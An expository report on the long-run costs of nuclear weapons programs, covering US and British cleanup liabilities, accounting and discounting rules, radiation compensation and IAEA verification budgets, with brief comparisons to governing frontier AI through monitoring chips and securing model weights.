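# The long-run costs of managing a dual-use technology after the fact: nuclear weapons and AI

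## Dual-use technology, legacy costs and how they are measured

A dual-use technology has valuable civilian uses and can also do harm on a large scale. Nuclear fission is the standard example. The same reaction heats water in a power station and drives a bomb, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can, with more work, enrich it for weapons. Researchers now often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history.

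A legacy cost is a cost that past development or use of a technology imposes on later years, such as cleaning up a contaminated site or compensating people whom the work made ill. Nuclear technology has a long history of such costs, while AI mostly does not have them yet. The remaining cleanup of American nuclear sites will cost more than half a trillion dollars, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. How much of that would earlier care have saved, and can anyone make a comparable estimate for AI before its legacy costs arise?

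### Two meanings of early governance

Early governance means the rules, safety practices, institutions and verification research that people put in place before a technology is widely used. Verification means using inspection, measurement or other evidence to find out whether a party keeps to an agreed rule.

People use "early governance" for two different activities. The first is careful domestic practice, in which a government or company treats its waste as it produces it, records what it buries and where, measures its workers' exposure, and lets outsiders inspect the program. It needs no foreign power's consent to do this. The second is international control, in which rival states agree on limits and accept checks on one another. This can fail even if each state is careful at home. Hatz similarly divides the AI literature into work on international institutions and agreements and work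 on domestic safety regulation.

Better waste tanks in the 1940s would have reduced cleanup costs but would not have affected the arms race. A treaty could in principle have helped with both, since a state that makes fewer bombs makes less waste, but rivals would have had to agree to it first. Because both measures would have reduced cleanup costs, adding their savings together counts some of the same waste twice.

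### From fission to frontier AI

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. In 1946 it presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, where the plan failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, was founded in 1957. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, came into force in 1970. The US Department of Energy (DOE) did not have an office for cleaning up its weapons sites until 1989, 44 years after the first bombs.

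Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Developers train these models on text, images and other data, which takes an enormous amount of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models). Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Hatz describes proposals to monitor advanced chips, the physical input to AI, roughly as arms controllers monitor fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). Other proposals focus on securing the weights. Chips are expensive and have to be shipped, housed and powered, while weights are a file, so nobody can be sure of recovering every copy after a theft.

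### What the money pays for

Five kinds of cost come up again and again in the nuclear record.

- **Cleanup** is the cost of removing, containing or disposing of hazardous waste, including whole buildings that have become waste. This is close to the definition that FASAB, the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, uses in its rules for US government accounts.
- **Compensation** goes to people whom the technology harmed, such as uranium miners, weapons workers and those who lived downwind of tests.
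- **Verification** pays for inspectors, instruments and laboratories. In the nuclear field much of it goes on safeguards, the inspections, accounting and monitoring by which the IAEA checks that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons.
- **Proliferation control** covers measures that stop more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous capability. Guarding or removing weapons-usable material abroad is an example.
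- **The remaining risk of catastrophe** is whatever chance of disaster is left after all the other spending, multiplied by the damage. Nobody sends an invoice for it.

Only some of these costs come from having governed too late, so their total is not the cost of the delay. Earlier care could have reduced the costs of cleanup and compensation. Verification is largely a cost of governance itself, and a world with strong treaties from the start would probably have spent more on inspectors. Some spending on proliferation control would be necessary in any world where fission is understood, and some of it deals with a spread of weapons that early control might have prevented.

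### Constant dollars, stocks and budgets

Nuclear costs span eighty years, and a dollar in 1945 bought roughly what 18 dollars bought in 2025. Estimators therefore convert sums into constant (or "real") dollars, which all have the purchasing power of one chosen base year. According to *Inflation Adjustments*, a chapter of GAO's cost-estimating guide, an estimate is reliable only if this conversion is correct. In its *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy gives the cleanup figure in fiscal 2025 dollars and warns that inflation could push actual payments well above it. The real burden would stay the same if all prices and incomes rose together, but it grows if the cost of cleanup work rises faster than other prices.

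An environmental liability is a government's recorded estimate of what it will cost to clean up contamination it is responsible for. It is like the balance on a mortgage, while a yearly budget is like the payments. The Department of Energy opened fiscal 2025 with a liability of $544.5 billion. During the year, cleanup work reduced it by $7.4 billion and related capital spending by another $1.5 billion, while revised estimates added $2.9 billion, leaving $538.6 billion at year-end. Adding the year's cleanup spending to the opening balance would count the same work twice, because that balance already includes the work's estimated cost.

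Dividing the cost of the remaining work by annual funding gives only a rough idea of how long the cleanup will take. The cleanup office had about $8.5 billion for fiscal 2025, and at that rate half a trillion dollars of work would take about 60 years. GAO reports that the office itself estimates the work could continue until 2122.

### What the government counts as a liability

FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 5* (1995) sets three conditions for including a cost in the stock: the event that causes the cost has already happened, a future payment is probable, and the payment is measurable. Agencies usually shorten these to "probable" and "reasonably estimable." "Probable" means more likely than not, except for lawsuits, where the standard uses "likely" because "more likely than not" suggests more precision than anyone has about a court case.

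FASAB's *Federal Financial Accounting And Auditing Technical Release 2* (1998) breaks the test into steps for contaminated sites. An agency first asks whether contamination is likely and whether the government is legally liable for it. If so, it looks for a completed study of the site, or experience with a similar site if there is no study, and then for a technology that could clean it up. If no such technology exists, the agency records only the costs of study and containment. If the estimate is a range and no figure in it is better than the others, the agency records the lowest.

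The accounting rule is stricter for damage that somebody else caused. The government may choose to pay for it, but it records a liability only once Congress has appropriated the money and a transaction has followed. In an example from FASAB, the government accepts responsibility for a $10 million cleanup, Congress appropriates $2 million, and a contractor has so far done $1 million of work. The government records a liability for only the $1 million of completed work.

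These rules tend to hold the booked figure down. The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) lists some of what is missing from the federal total:

- the cost of cleaning up DOE sites that nobody yet has a feasible way to clean (the accounts do include the cost of watching them)
- some of the monitoring that DOE expects to continue after 2100
- buried chemical munitions, because nobody knows how many there are

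A figure can also pass the test but have weak support. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that KPMG, DOE's outside auditor, accepted the department's fiscal 2025 accounts except for the cleanup estimates at four sites and offices.

A deeper problem for catastrophic risks is that the test works as a threshold. An agency that faces a 60 percent chance of having to pay $100 billion for something it has already done books the whole $100 billion. At 40 percent, it books nothing and describes the exposure in a note. If the chance is "remote," which the standard explains as "slight," it need not report anything. The test does not apply at all to a future nuclear war or AI disaster, because there is no past event to account for.

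### Present value

The booked cleanup figure is at current cost, so a dollar of work due in 2090 counts the same as a dollar due next year. To compare a distant bill with money spent today, economists convert it to a present value, which GAO defines in its budget glossary as the worth of future costs "in terms of money paid immediately." A later dollar is worth less because whoever holds the money can invest it in the meantime. For a cost C due in t years, at a yearly discount rate r:

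PV = C / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a cost of $100 billion due in 50 years is divided by 1.03 to the 50th power, about 4.38, which gives a present value of $22.8 billion. At 7 percent the divisor is about 29.5 and the present value is $3.4 billion. Timing also matters a lot. If the $100 billion were instead spread over the 50 years at $2 billion a year, which is closer to how cleanup works, the present value would be about $51 billion at 3 percent and $28 billion at 7 percent.

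Economists disagree about the right discount rate. The case for seven percent is that public spending displaces private investment, which has earned roughly that much before tax. The case for lower rates is that they are closer to what the government pays to borrow, or to how people trade consumption now against consumption later. Neither argument was really designed for costs that fall on people not yet born.

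US policy has alternated between the two. Most recently, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), revoked the 2023 guidelines for benefit-cost analysis and brought back those of 1992, with their 7 percent rate. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB had already replaced its 2023 guidelines for regulations, which had a default rate of 2 percent, with the 2003 version. OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, also uses 7 percent to track the costs of new rules. Under the method in its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, OIRA records an ongoing cost of $200 million that starts a year later as $187 million.

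Agencies can use a lower rate in cost-effectiveness analysis, where they have usually settled on a goal and want the cheapest way to reach it. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) gives a real 30-year rate of 2.0 percent, which agencies may also use for longer projects. At that rate, the $100 billion has a present value of about $37 billion. The same government can therefore value the same distant bill at $37 billion or $3.4 billion, depending on the kind of analysis.

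The discount rate and the dollar amounts also have to treat inflation the same way. Vought's nominal 30-year rate of 4.1 percent includes expected inflation, so applying it to constant dollars would wrongly reduce the $100 billion to about $13 billion.

### When early spending pays for itself

Suppose somebody proposes to spend an amount E today in order to avoid part of a later cost L. Call the share of L that the action would avoid, if it worked, s, and call the chance that it works p. The expected saving is p × s × L. It arrives late, so it needs discounting, and early spending breaks even or better when:

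p × s × PV(L) > E

Suppose E is $1 billion, L is the $100 billion due in 50 years, and the action would avoid 30 percent of L. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of success that would justify the spending.

| Discount rate | Present value of L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $37 billion | 9% |
| 3% | $22.8 billion | 15% |
| 7% | $3.4 billion | 98% |

At a discount rate of 2 or 3 percent, the project is worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed, but at 7 percent the same project has to be almost certain to succeed.

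E should include both budgeted spending and the benefits people lose when a safety rule delays a power station or a useful AI model. Most serious objections to early governance would concern these lost benefits. If the spending runs over several years, it also needs to be discounted.

When the later cost is uncertain, L is an expected cost. A 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe in 50 years has an expected cost of $100 billion, which counts the same under the rule as a certain cleanup bill of that size, even though the federal accounts would show nothing. Many people would pay more than the expected value to avoid a ruinous loss, so for catastrophes the rule is, if anything, too strict.

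Audits can provide at least part of L in the nuclear case, but not s or p, which depend on what would have happened, and what it would have cost, had somebody chosen differently. An engineer can at least make an estimate for better waste tanks by looking at sites that have them, but p for a treaty that the Soviet Union turned down relies on a historian's judgment.

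## Audits of nuclear cleanup and compensation

In the United States, staff at each contaminated nuclear site estimate what the remaining cleanup will cost. DOE publishes the total in its yearly accounts, its outside auditor KPMG checks whether DOE has evidence for the estimates, and GAO examines why they change. Harm to people's health is not estimated and audited in this way, and the main record of it is what compensation programs have paid.

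### The federal bill since 1997

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Energy, reports that the federal environmental liability was $667.3 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, including $538.6 billion owed by DOE. The Treasury Department attributes $108.0 billion of that total to the Department of Defense, for nuclear-powered ships, chemical weapons and polluted bases. Most of the federal liability is therefore for nuclear cleanup. The total barely changed during the year because DOE's share fell by $5.9 billion while Defense's rose by $6.9 billion.

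Over a longer period, from fiscal 1997 to fiscal 2024, GAO's figure for the total rose from $212 billion to $666 billion, or 4.3 percent a year. Much of that increase is inflation, since consumer prices nearly doubled. After adjusting for inflation, the total grew about 1.8 percent a year, or 60 percent overall.

The table gives figures for some of the years between, in billions of dollars. The last two columns convert each figure to 2025 consumer prices, rounded to the nearest $10 billion.

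| Fiscal year | Federal total | DOE share | Federal total, 2025 dollars | DOE share, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 212 | – | 430 | – |
| 2004 | 249 | – | 430 | – |
| 2018 | – | 494 | – | 640 |
| 2020 | – | 512 | – | 640 |
| 2022 | – | 520 | – | 570 |
| 2024 | 666 | 544.5 | 690 | 560 |
| 2025 | 667.3 | 538.6 | 670 | 540 |

Adjusted for inflation, the bill was no higher in 2004 than in 1997. Much of the later rise came in fiscal 2018, when DOE's liability grew by $110 billion. The Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reported that most of this increase came from the Hanford site in Washington State. The waste had been there for decades, but DOE changed its estimate of the cost of dealing with it. The 4.3 percent growth rate is a poor guide to the future because it averages flat periods with a few large corrections.

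DOE's share has fallen by about $100 billion in real terms since 2020. Completed cleanup work explains a little under half of that. The rest reflects DOE estimates that have risen more slowly than consumer prices, either because some of the remaining work has become cheaper or because the estimates are out of date. DOE adjusts for inflation every year but revises its figures for other reasons at the same time, so it is hard to tell which.

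DOE's cleanup office spent about $170 billion between 1989 and the late 2010s, according to GAO. If later years cost about as much as fiscal 2025 did, the total is now near $230 billion. GAO found that from 2011 to 2020 the office's liability grew faster than the office could spend. If the early estimates had been right, the spending would have reduced the liability.

The Department of Energy (DOE) does not discount the cleanup liability, but it discounts other items in the same accounts. It records its loans at net present value, and it records $858 million of future payments to electric utilities as $819 million. If DOE spent $8.5 billion a year until it had paid the whole cleanup bill, the present value of that spending would be about $300 billion at a 2 percent discount rate and $120 billion at 7 percent.

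### Why the estimates rise

For its March 2026 audit, GAO picked 12 construction and demolition projects, most of them costing over $100 million, and 13 long-running operations that cost roughly $1 billion or more each. It took cost and schedule data from DOE's databases, interviewed officials at 11 sites, and compared the results with those of a similar audit in 2022. Cost estimates had risen by a net $75 billion or so for the operations and by about $2 billion for the projects.

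DOE officials told GAO that they already knew of the increases that make up the $75 billion and had included them in earlier estimates for Congress. Headquarters had not entered them in its database by the time of the 2022 audit. Some of the $75 billion therefore reflects late data entry, and the total is not an addition to the booked liability.

Estimates rise partly because nobody knows exactly what is in the ground. GAO notes that in many countries, waste has often accumulated over long periods with incomplete or incorrect records. DOE lists about 11,740 places from which contaminants could escape, and it has not chosen a final remedy for all of them. Projects can also run into unexpected geology. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a contractor building a plant to remove mercury from water found the bedrock deeper than expected and had to redesign part of the plant. Officials now expect the $224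 million project to cost at least $100 million more.

Regulators have also left some of the most expensive decisions open. At West Valley in New York, DOE based its estimate on the cheapest remedy, closing the waste tanks and a burial area in place. GAO reported in 2021 that finishing the site could cost from $1.4 billion to $10.6 billion, with digging everything up at the high end. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, has 17 old landfills awaiting cleanup, and DOE assumes it can cover nearly half of them with a protective barrier. In 2023 the state proposed that DOE excavate one of them instead, which would add hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost. DOE has been trying to delay that cleanup.

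GAO has also called bad management a key contributor to the growing liability. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico salt beds, a new ventilation system came in more than two years late and $197 million above the estimate in the 2022 audit. In its own analysis, DOE blamed the contractor's limited experience with such projects and the trouble both DOE and the contractor had keeping qualified staff. But of six projects that DOE finished between the two audits, five cost less and took less time than planned. The exception was the demolition of a plutonium plant at Hanford, which cost $204 million instead of the planned $73 million.

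Delay is expensive because DOE has to guard a site, supply it with water and power, and keep its buildings from falling down for as long as it stays open. According to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup Costs Continue to Spiral* (2026), DOE spends about $781 million a year maintaining facilities at its cleanup sites. Many of these facilities are 50 to 70 years old, and the maintenance budget has nearly doubled in five years. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the roof of a disused building is coming apart, which will probably make the building more expensive to demolish. At Hanford alone, general services such as utilities, security and fire protection are estimated to cost $41.2 billion through 2112.

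Some costs continue after a cleanup is finished. A separate DOE office looks after completed sites, and its liability was $7.35 billion in fiscal 2019, according to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2020). Officials expected the liability to grow as the office took on more sites.

Better records in the 1950s would have saved money on the first of these causes, and perhaps some on the second, but they would not have helped with an inexperienced contractor in the 2020s. Part of the growth in the bill therefore comes from managing the cleanup badly, and earlier governance of the weapons program would have reduced that part only by leaving less to clean up.

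### Hanford

The US government built Hanford during the Second World War to make plutonium. Workers dissolved spent reactor fuel in acid to extract it, which left large amounts of highly radioactive liquid. Engineers stored the liquid in carbon steel tanks because stainless steel was scarce. Acid eats through carbon steel, so they first had to neutralize the waste with lye and water, which considerably increased its volume. Schwartz, who led a major study of nuclear weapons costs, recounts that the tanks were a stopgap, but nobody went back to the problem after the war. Some of the tanks leaked. Officials said for years that the waste would take centuries to reach the groundwater, but it took decades.

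By the time production ended in 1988, Hanford had generated about 525 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste. Some of it went directly into the soil. About 56 million gallons are now in 177 underground tanks, which account for most of the cleanup cost. According to GAO, DOE estimates that treating the tank waste and closing the tanks will cost $177 billion and be completed in 2079. That estimate is $68 billion higher than in the 2022 audit, an increase that makes up about nine-tenths of the $75 billion rise across DOE's largest operations. By comparison, the remaining work on contaminated soil and old landfills at eight sites comes to about $15 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Better info could help reduce DOE cleanup costs, GAO report finds* (2025).

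DOE officials attribute the $68 billion to a change in the order in which they plan to empty the tanks. Under the new order, they can empty fewer tanks at once, so the work takes longer.

DOE plans to separate the waste into a small, very radioactive part and a much larger, less radioactive part called low-activity waste. It intends to vitrify the first part and at least some of the second, which means melting the waste together with glass-forming materials and letting it harden. DOE has been building the plant to do this for over 20 years. The current estimate for the plant is $18.5 billion, excluding construction of the section for the most radioactive waste, which could cost up to $14 billion more. DOE slowed work on that section from 2012 to 2022 because of technical problems, some of which it has still not solved.

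The main alternative for the low-activity waste is grout, a cement-like material that sets at ordinary temperatures. In a 2020 report to Congress, DOE estimated that approaches of this kind could save up to $210 billion at Hanford. That exceeds the entire current estimate of $177 billion, so DOE must have measured the saving against a more expensive plan or in different dollars. GAO gives a smaller figure, saying it has identified ways to save more than $100 billion across the cleanup program, or nearly a fifth of DOE's liability.

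Glass should hold some long-lived contaminants better than grout over very long periods. But GAO believes that grouting part of the waste would save tens of billions of dollars and reduce some risks, since treatment could start sooner and the waste would spend less time in old tanks. In January 2025 DOE, the Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State agreed on a plan under which DOE would grout low-activity waste from 22 tanks and dispose of it elsewhere, if the rules allow it. DOE has not yet included its recent agreements with the regulators in the $177 billion estimate, which officials expect to fall when it does.

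Costs at Savannah River suggest how much the treatment method matters. Its tanks also hold liquid waste from making plutonium, about 34 million gallons of it. DOE vitrifies the most radioactive part and turns the rest into a grout called saltstone. The estimate for that work is $30.3 billion, or about $900 a gallon, compared with more than $3,000 a gallon at Hanford. The comparison is rough because Savannah River already has its main treatment plants and Hanford's waste is more varied. Still, Savannah River's estimate fell by $7.5 billion between the two audits while Hanford's rose. GAO attributes $5 billion of savings at Savannah River partly to a new contract that rewards the amount of radioactivity removed from the tanks rather than the number of gallons.

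The wartime choice of steel for the tanks and the postwar decision to leave them alone created the problem at Hanford. But the booked liability is the cost of one particular plan for dealing with it, and Washington State and DOE could change that cost by tens of billions of dollars through negotiation. The figure therefore reflects current choices as well as careless production in the 1940s.

### How well DOE can support its figures

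*The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), by the DOE Office of Inspector General, reports that KPMG could not get enough evidence for the cleanup estimates of two offices, one covering the uranium enrichment plants at Portsmouth and Paducah and the other covering the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. KPMG also found problems with the allowance for unexpected costs at Savannah River and with DOE's changes to its estimates at Hanford. GAO puts the unsupported or inaccurate amount at $66.1 billion, about 12 percent of DOE's liability. KPMG could not say whether the right figures would be higher or lower.

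GAO had similar trouble with six of the 13 operations it studied. The sites and headquarters gave different current cost estimates for them, and headquarters could not always explain why. DOE requires each site to estimate its costs from beginning to end, but by May 2025 headquarters had approved only four of the 15 estimates. It had given the remaining reviews a lower priority because it was short of staff. Nine of the 11 sites GAO contacted had lost key staff since January 2025.

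Older figures are probably less reliable. GAO reviewed the fiscal 2004 liability and called it "currently not auditable." The growth rate is measured from an even older figure, the $212 billion of 1997, so some of the growth may only reflect better bookkeeping.

The accounting rules tend to keep the recorded liability low, but individual estimates can be much too high. DOE's Office of Naval Reactors, which supports the Navy's nuclear fleet, had estimated that one set of demolition and decontamination jobs would cost $5.8 billion. DOE's main cleanup office, which has a national network of experienced contractors, expects to do the same work for about $1 billion, according to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026). Naval Reactors had expected to finish in 2050 and now aims for 2035, though it may not have enough money to work that fast.

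### The Atomic Audit study

The official liability covers only future cleanup. The standard source for the cost of the whole American nuclear weapons program is still *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 book from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Schwartz, the book's editor, explained in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (1998) that the government had never added up this cost. His team spent four years reconstructing it, from the first government research in 1940 to the end of 1996. Their sources included a formerly secret Pentagon database with the yearly cost of every major defense program since 1962. The team converted all costs to 1996 dollars.

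The Brookings Institution's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998) estimates that the United States spent $5,481.1 billion on nuclear weapons through 1996, or $5,821.0 billion including the future costs of waste and dismantlement.

| Purpose | Billions of 1996 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers, missiles, submarines and other means of delivery | 3,241 | 56% |
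| Defense against nuclear attack | 937 | 16% |
| Command, communications and intelligence | 831 | 14% |
| Developing, testing and building warheads | 409 | 7% |
| Managing and cleaning up waste | 365 | 6% |
| Dismantling weapons and disposing of surplus material | 31 | 0.5% |
| Compensating victims | 2 | 0.04% |

Some $320 billion of the cleanup figure and $20 billion of the dismantlement figure were projections.

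*Atomic Audit* describes its total as a minimum. The weakest part of the estimate is the cost of ordinary forces that also had nuclear jobs, such as fighter aircraft that could carry nuclear or conventional bombs. Because the Pentagon's budget did not separate the two roles, the study assigned 15 percent of the cost of these forces to nuclear weapons, which comes to $1.2 trillion. Schwartz suspected that the true share in the 1950s and 1960s might have been close to 50 percent. Using 20 percent for the whole period would add $400 billion, more than the entire cleanup bill. The total therefore shows the scale of the program but is much less reliable for anything that depends on its second digit.

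The Brookings cleanup estimate has proved more accurate than the government's. In fiscal 1997 the whole federal government booked a cleanup liability of $212 billion, while the Brookings estimate was $320 billion for nuclear weapons waste alone. Schwartz also predicted that cleaning up the weapons plants would cost about as much as making the weapons had. The $409 billion spent on warheads is about $840 billion in 2025 dollars. DOE's cleanup spending so far and the spending it still expects total about $770 billion, or more if the older spending is adjusted for inflation. The comparison is inexact because DOE is also cleaning up after civilian research, but the prediction looks about right.

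A natural objection to the $5.8 trillion figure is that it isn't compared with the cost of an alternative. In *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jack Mendelsohn praised the research but argued that holding off the Soviet Union with conventional forces alone would have cost the United States and its allies considerably more. If so, nuclear weapons saved money overall. Schwartz replies to such arguments that nuclear weapons never replaced conventional forces. The United States built large arsenals of both and spent two and a half times as much on the conventional one. Neither can prove his case from spending records, because they cover only the policy the government chose.

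That dispute matters less for cleanup, since a country can keep a nuclear arsenal and still manage its waste. More usefully, Schwartz observes that the armed services had to buy their own missiles and aircraft, while the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, paid for the warheads. The warheads were therefore free to Army and Air Force planners, and former officials have said that the stockpile would have been significantly smaller if the services had had to pay for them. The people who ordered the warheads did not pay for the waste either, and most of the cleanup costs came after they had retired.

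### Compensation for radiation exposure

Compensation made up a tiny part of the *Atomic Audit* total, even though many people were exposed. About 600,000 people worked in American nuclear weapons facilities. Several plants kept no consistent records of their workers' radiation exposure, and officials at one or more of them entered false readings, according to Schwartz. When sick workers claimed compensation, DOE spent millions of dollars on lawyers to avoid paying even one of them, because it feared that others would follow. Uranium miners, many of them Navajo, worked in unventilated mines without respirators, and many developed lung cancer. The government knew of the danger but wanted to keep the price of uranium low.

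The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which Congress passed in 1990, offers fixed payments to uranium workers, people who took part in nuclear tests, and "downwinders," who lived where fallout landed. Claimants must show that they worked or lived in a covered area during a covered period and later developed a listed disease, but they do not have to prove that radiation caused it. By early 1998 the program had paid $225 million to some 2,700 people, an average of about $83,000, and by 2024 it had paid over $2.6 billion. A separate program for nuclear weapons workers, which Congress created in 2000, has paid more than $20 billion in compensation and medical bills.

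Congress let the 1990 program lapse in June 2024 and revived it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. The new version pays downwinders $100,000, twice what most of them could get before, and covers more of the western states. Downwinders of the first atomic test, held in New Mexico in July 1945, became eligible 80 years after it. The program now also covers uranium workers employed as late as 1990 and people who lived near certain sites with waste from the weapons program in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

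Most of the exposure behind these payments was over by 1990, so the growth in payments since then mainly reflects who was eligible and how many of them applied. Congress doubled the cost of past harm to many downwinders by doubling their awards. The totals do not measure the harm. An award of $100,000 for a fatal cancer is far below the roughly $10 million or more at which federal agencies value preventing one death when they assess new safety rules. If awards had been set on that basis, compensation would be a much larger part of the legacy cost. The United States has spent or booked more than twenty times as much on contaminated land and buildings as it has paid to people.

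### The British estimate

Britain's nuclear weapons program was smaller but left a similar kind of problem. Most of the cost is at Sellafield, on the coast of northwest England, where the government made plutonium for its first bombs and later reprocessed fuel from power stations. Some of the waste there is in open-air ponds and concrete silos whose builders gave little thought to emptying them. In 2024 the National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to GAO, reported that cleaning up Sellafield would cost an estimated £136 billion and take until 2125. The cost estimate had risen by nearly a fifth since 2019.

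The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the body in charge, has been more open than DOE about the uncertainty in its cost estimates. In 2019 it gave a central estimate of £124 billion for cleaning up all its sites over about 120 years, with a range of £99 billion to £232 billion. DOE's accounts give a single figure for a cleanup of comparable length and difficulty.

Britain also discounts its liability. The liability in the authority's accounts rose from about £70 billion to about £161 billion in 2015–16, almost entirely because the Treasury had changed the discount rates. Some of the new rates were negative after inflation, so a pound of work in the distant future counted for more than a pound of work today, and the discounted liability exceeded the undiscounted estimate of about £117 billion. Changes in discount rates cannot affect the American figure, because DOE does not discount it.

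### Costs outside the accounts

Some harm never led to a compensation claim. Miners who died of lung cancer before 1990 could not apply, though their survivors sometimes could. A worker whose plant kept no exposure records may never have connected an illness with the job. Epidemiologists can estimate the extra cancers from fallout and plant work, but they rely on models of how much radiation people received, and auditors have nothing to check the estimates against.

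Other nuclear states have published far less. The Soviet Union built an arsenal as large as the American one and contaminated rivers and land around its plutonium plants, but neither Russia nor China has an equivalent of *Atomic Audit*. Schwartz argued that secrecy added to the cost, because officials found it easier to put production first and cut corners when nobody could inspect their work. If he is right, the countries that have published the least may well have the highest costs relative to the size of their programs. The American and British figures come from countries that eventually allowed audits, so they are a doubtful guide to the world total.

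The accounts also don't show how much of the cost was avoidable. Schwartz believes the government could have avoided or substantially reduced many of the problems if it had thought about waste while it was expanding production, but he gives no percentage. An auditor couldn't supply one either. DOE's books contain an estimate for emptying 177 tanks at Hanford, but to calculate the savings from better tanks, someone would have to work out what stainless steel tanks would have cost in 1943 and what the waste inside them would cost to treat today.

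## Budgets for nuclear verification and proliferation control

Cleanup estimates are forecasts, and some have been wrong by tens of billions of dollars. The cost of checking that countries keep their nuclear commitments is easier to establish, because inspection agencies do much the same work every year and publish their budgets. But these budgets show only what governments agreed to pay, which may be less than the work requires. Much of the spending to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also comes from other budgets.

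### How safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. A country with power reactors may legally own tonnes of it. The inspectors' job is to notice if any goes missing before anyone can turn it into a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they do it.

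Verification starts with a declaration, in which the state lists its nuclear facilities, provides their floor plans and reports how much material each one holds. Even a false declaration is useful, because inspectors can check its details against everything else the state reports. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping papers listed a different use, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor.

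Plant operators then keep accounts of the material. For each part of a plant, over a given period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be zero, but in a plant that handles powders and liquids it rarely is, because every measurement has some error. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. Critics consider those amounts several times too high. Accounting alone therefore can't protect such a plant.

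Inspectors visit declared facilities to compare the accounts with what is actually there. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories. They usually come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how fast a state could make a weapon from the material. Measuring everything precisely would cost far too much, so they measure a random sample. If a state has taken a little material from a fraction f of its containers, the chance that a sample of n containers includes at least one of them is roughly:

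P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a state has taken material from 5 percent of the containers, a sample of 45 gives a 90 percent chance of detection, and a sample of 90 gives 99 percent. The IAEA accepts 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material. A state could instead empty a single container out of a thousand, which a sample of 45 would probably miss. But an empty container is easy to recognize, so inspectors also make quick, rough checks on a large number of containers.

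Seals and cameras save much of this work. If they show that nobody has opened a store since the last visit, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Once inspectors lose it, they have to measure all the material again, provided they can still find it.

The IAEA's original agreements let it inspect places that a state had declared but gave it little power to look for secret ones. More than half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear members have since adopted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into many more sites at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, anywhere in the country. Inspectors can then use environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks it for particles of nuclear material that shouldn't be there. The IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence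 agencies to decide where to sample.

### What the inspectors cost

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification in 2026, or 39 percent of an operational budget of €436.1 million. The rest pays for administration and for work on nuclear safety, power, medicine and farming. About 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field activities a year in some 180 countries, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). The verification budget therefore averages about €57,000 per activity, including supporting laboratories and offices, and less than €1 million per country.

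| Verification item | Millions of euros, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection divisions | 68.6 | 40% |
| Instruments | 25.0 | 15% |
| Computer systems | 18.2 | 11% |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 11% |
| Analysis of information | 14.4 | 8% |
| Laboratories | 12.6 | 7% |
| Planning, training and special projects | 11.4 | 7% |
| Other verification work | 3.2 | 2% |

Most of the money goes to staff, with salaries and benefits taking up 74 percent of the operational budget across the whole agency. Inspections take more time as the number of facilities grows and as their contents become harder to measure, and the IAEA now applies safeguards to a record amount of material. Some new facilities also need their own verification methods. Finland and Sweden are preparing to bury spent fuel in deep repositories, where inspectors will not be able to recount it. Japan is building a plant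 to make reactor fuel that contains plutonium, and the IAEA wants €3.4 million in 2026 to develop safeguards for the plant, of which the regular budget covers €1 million.

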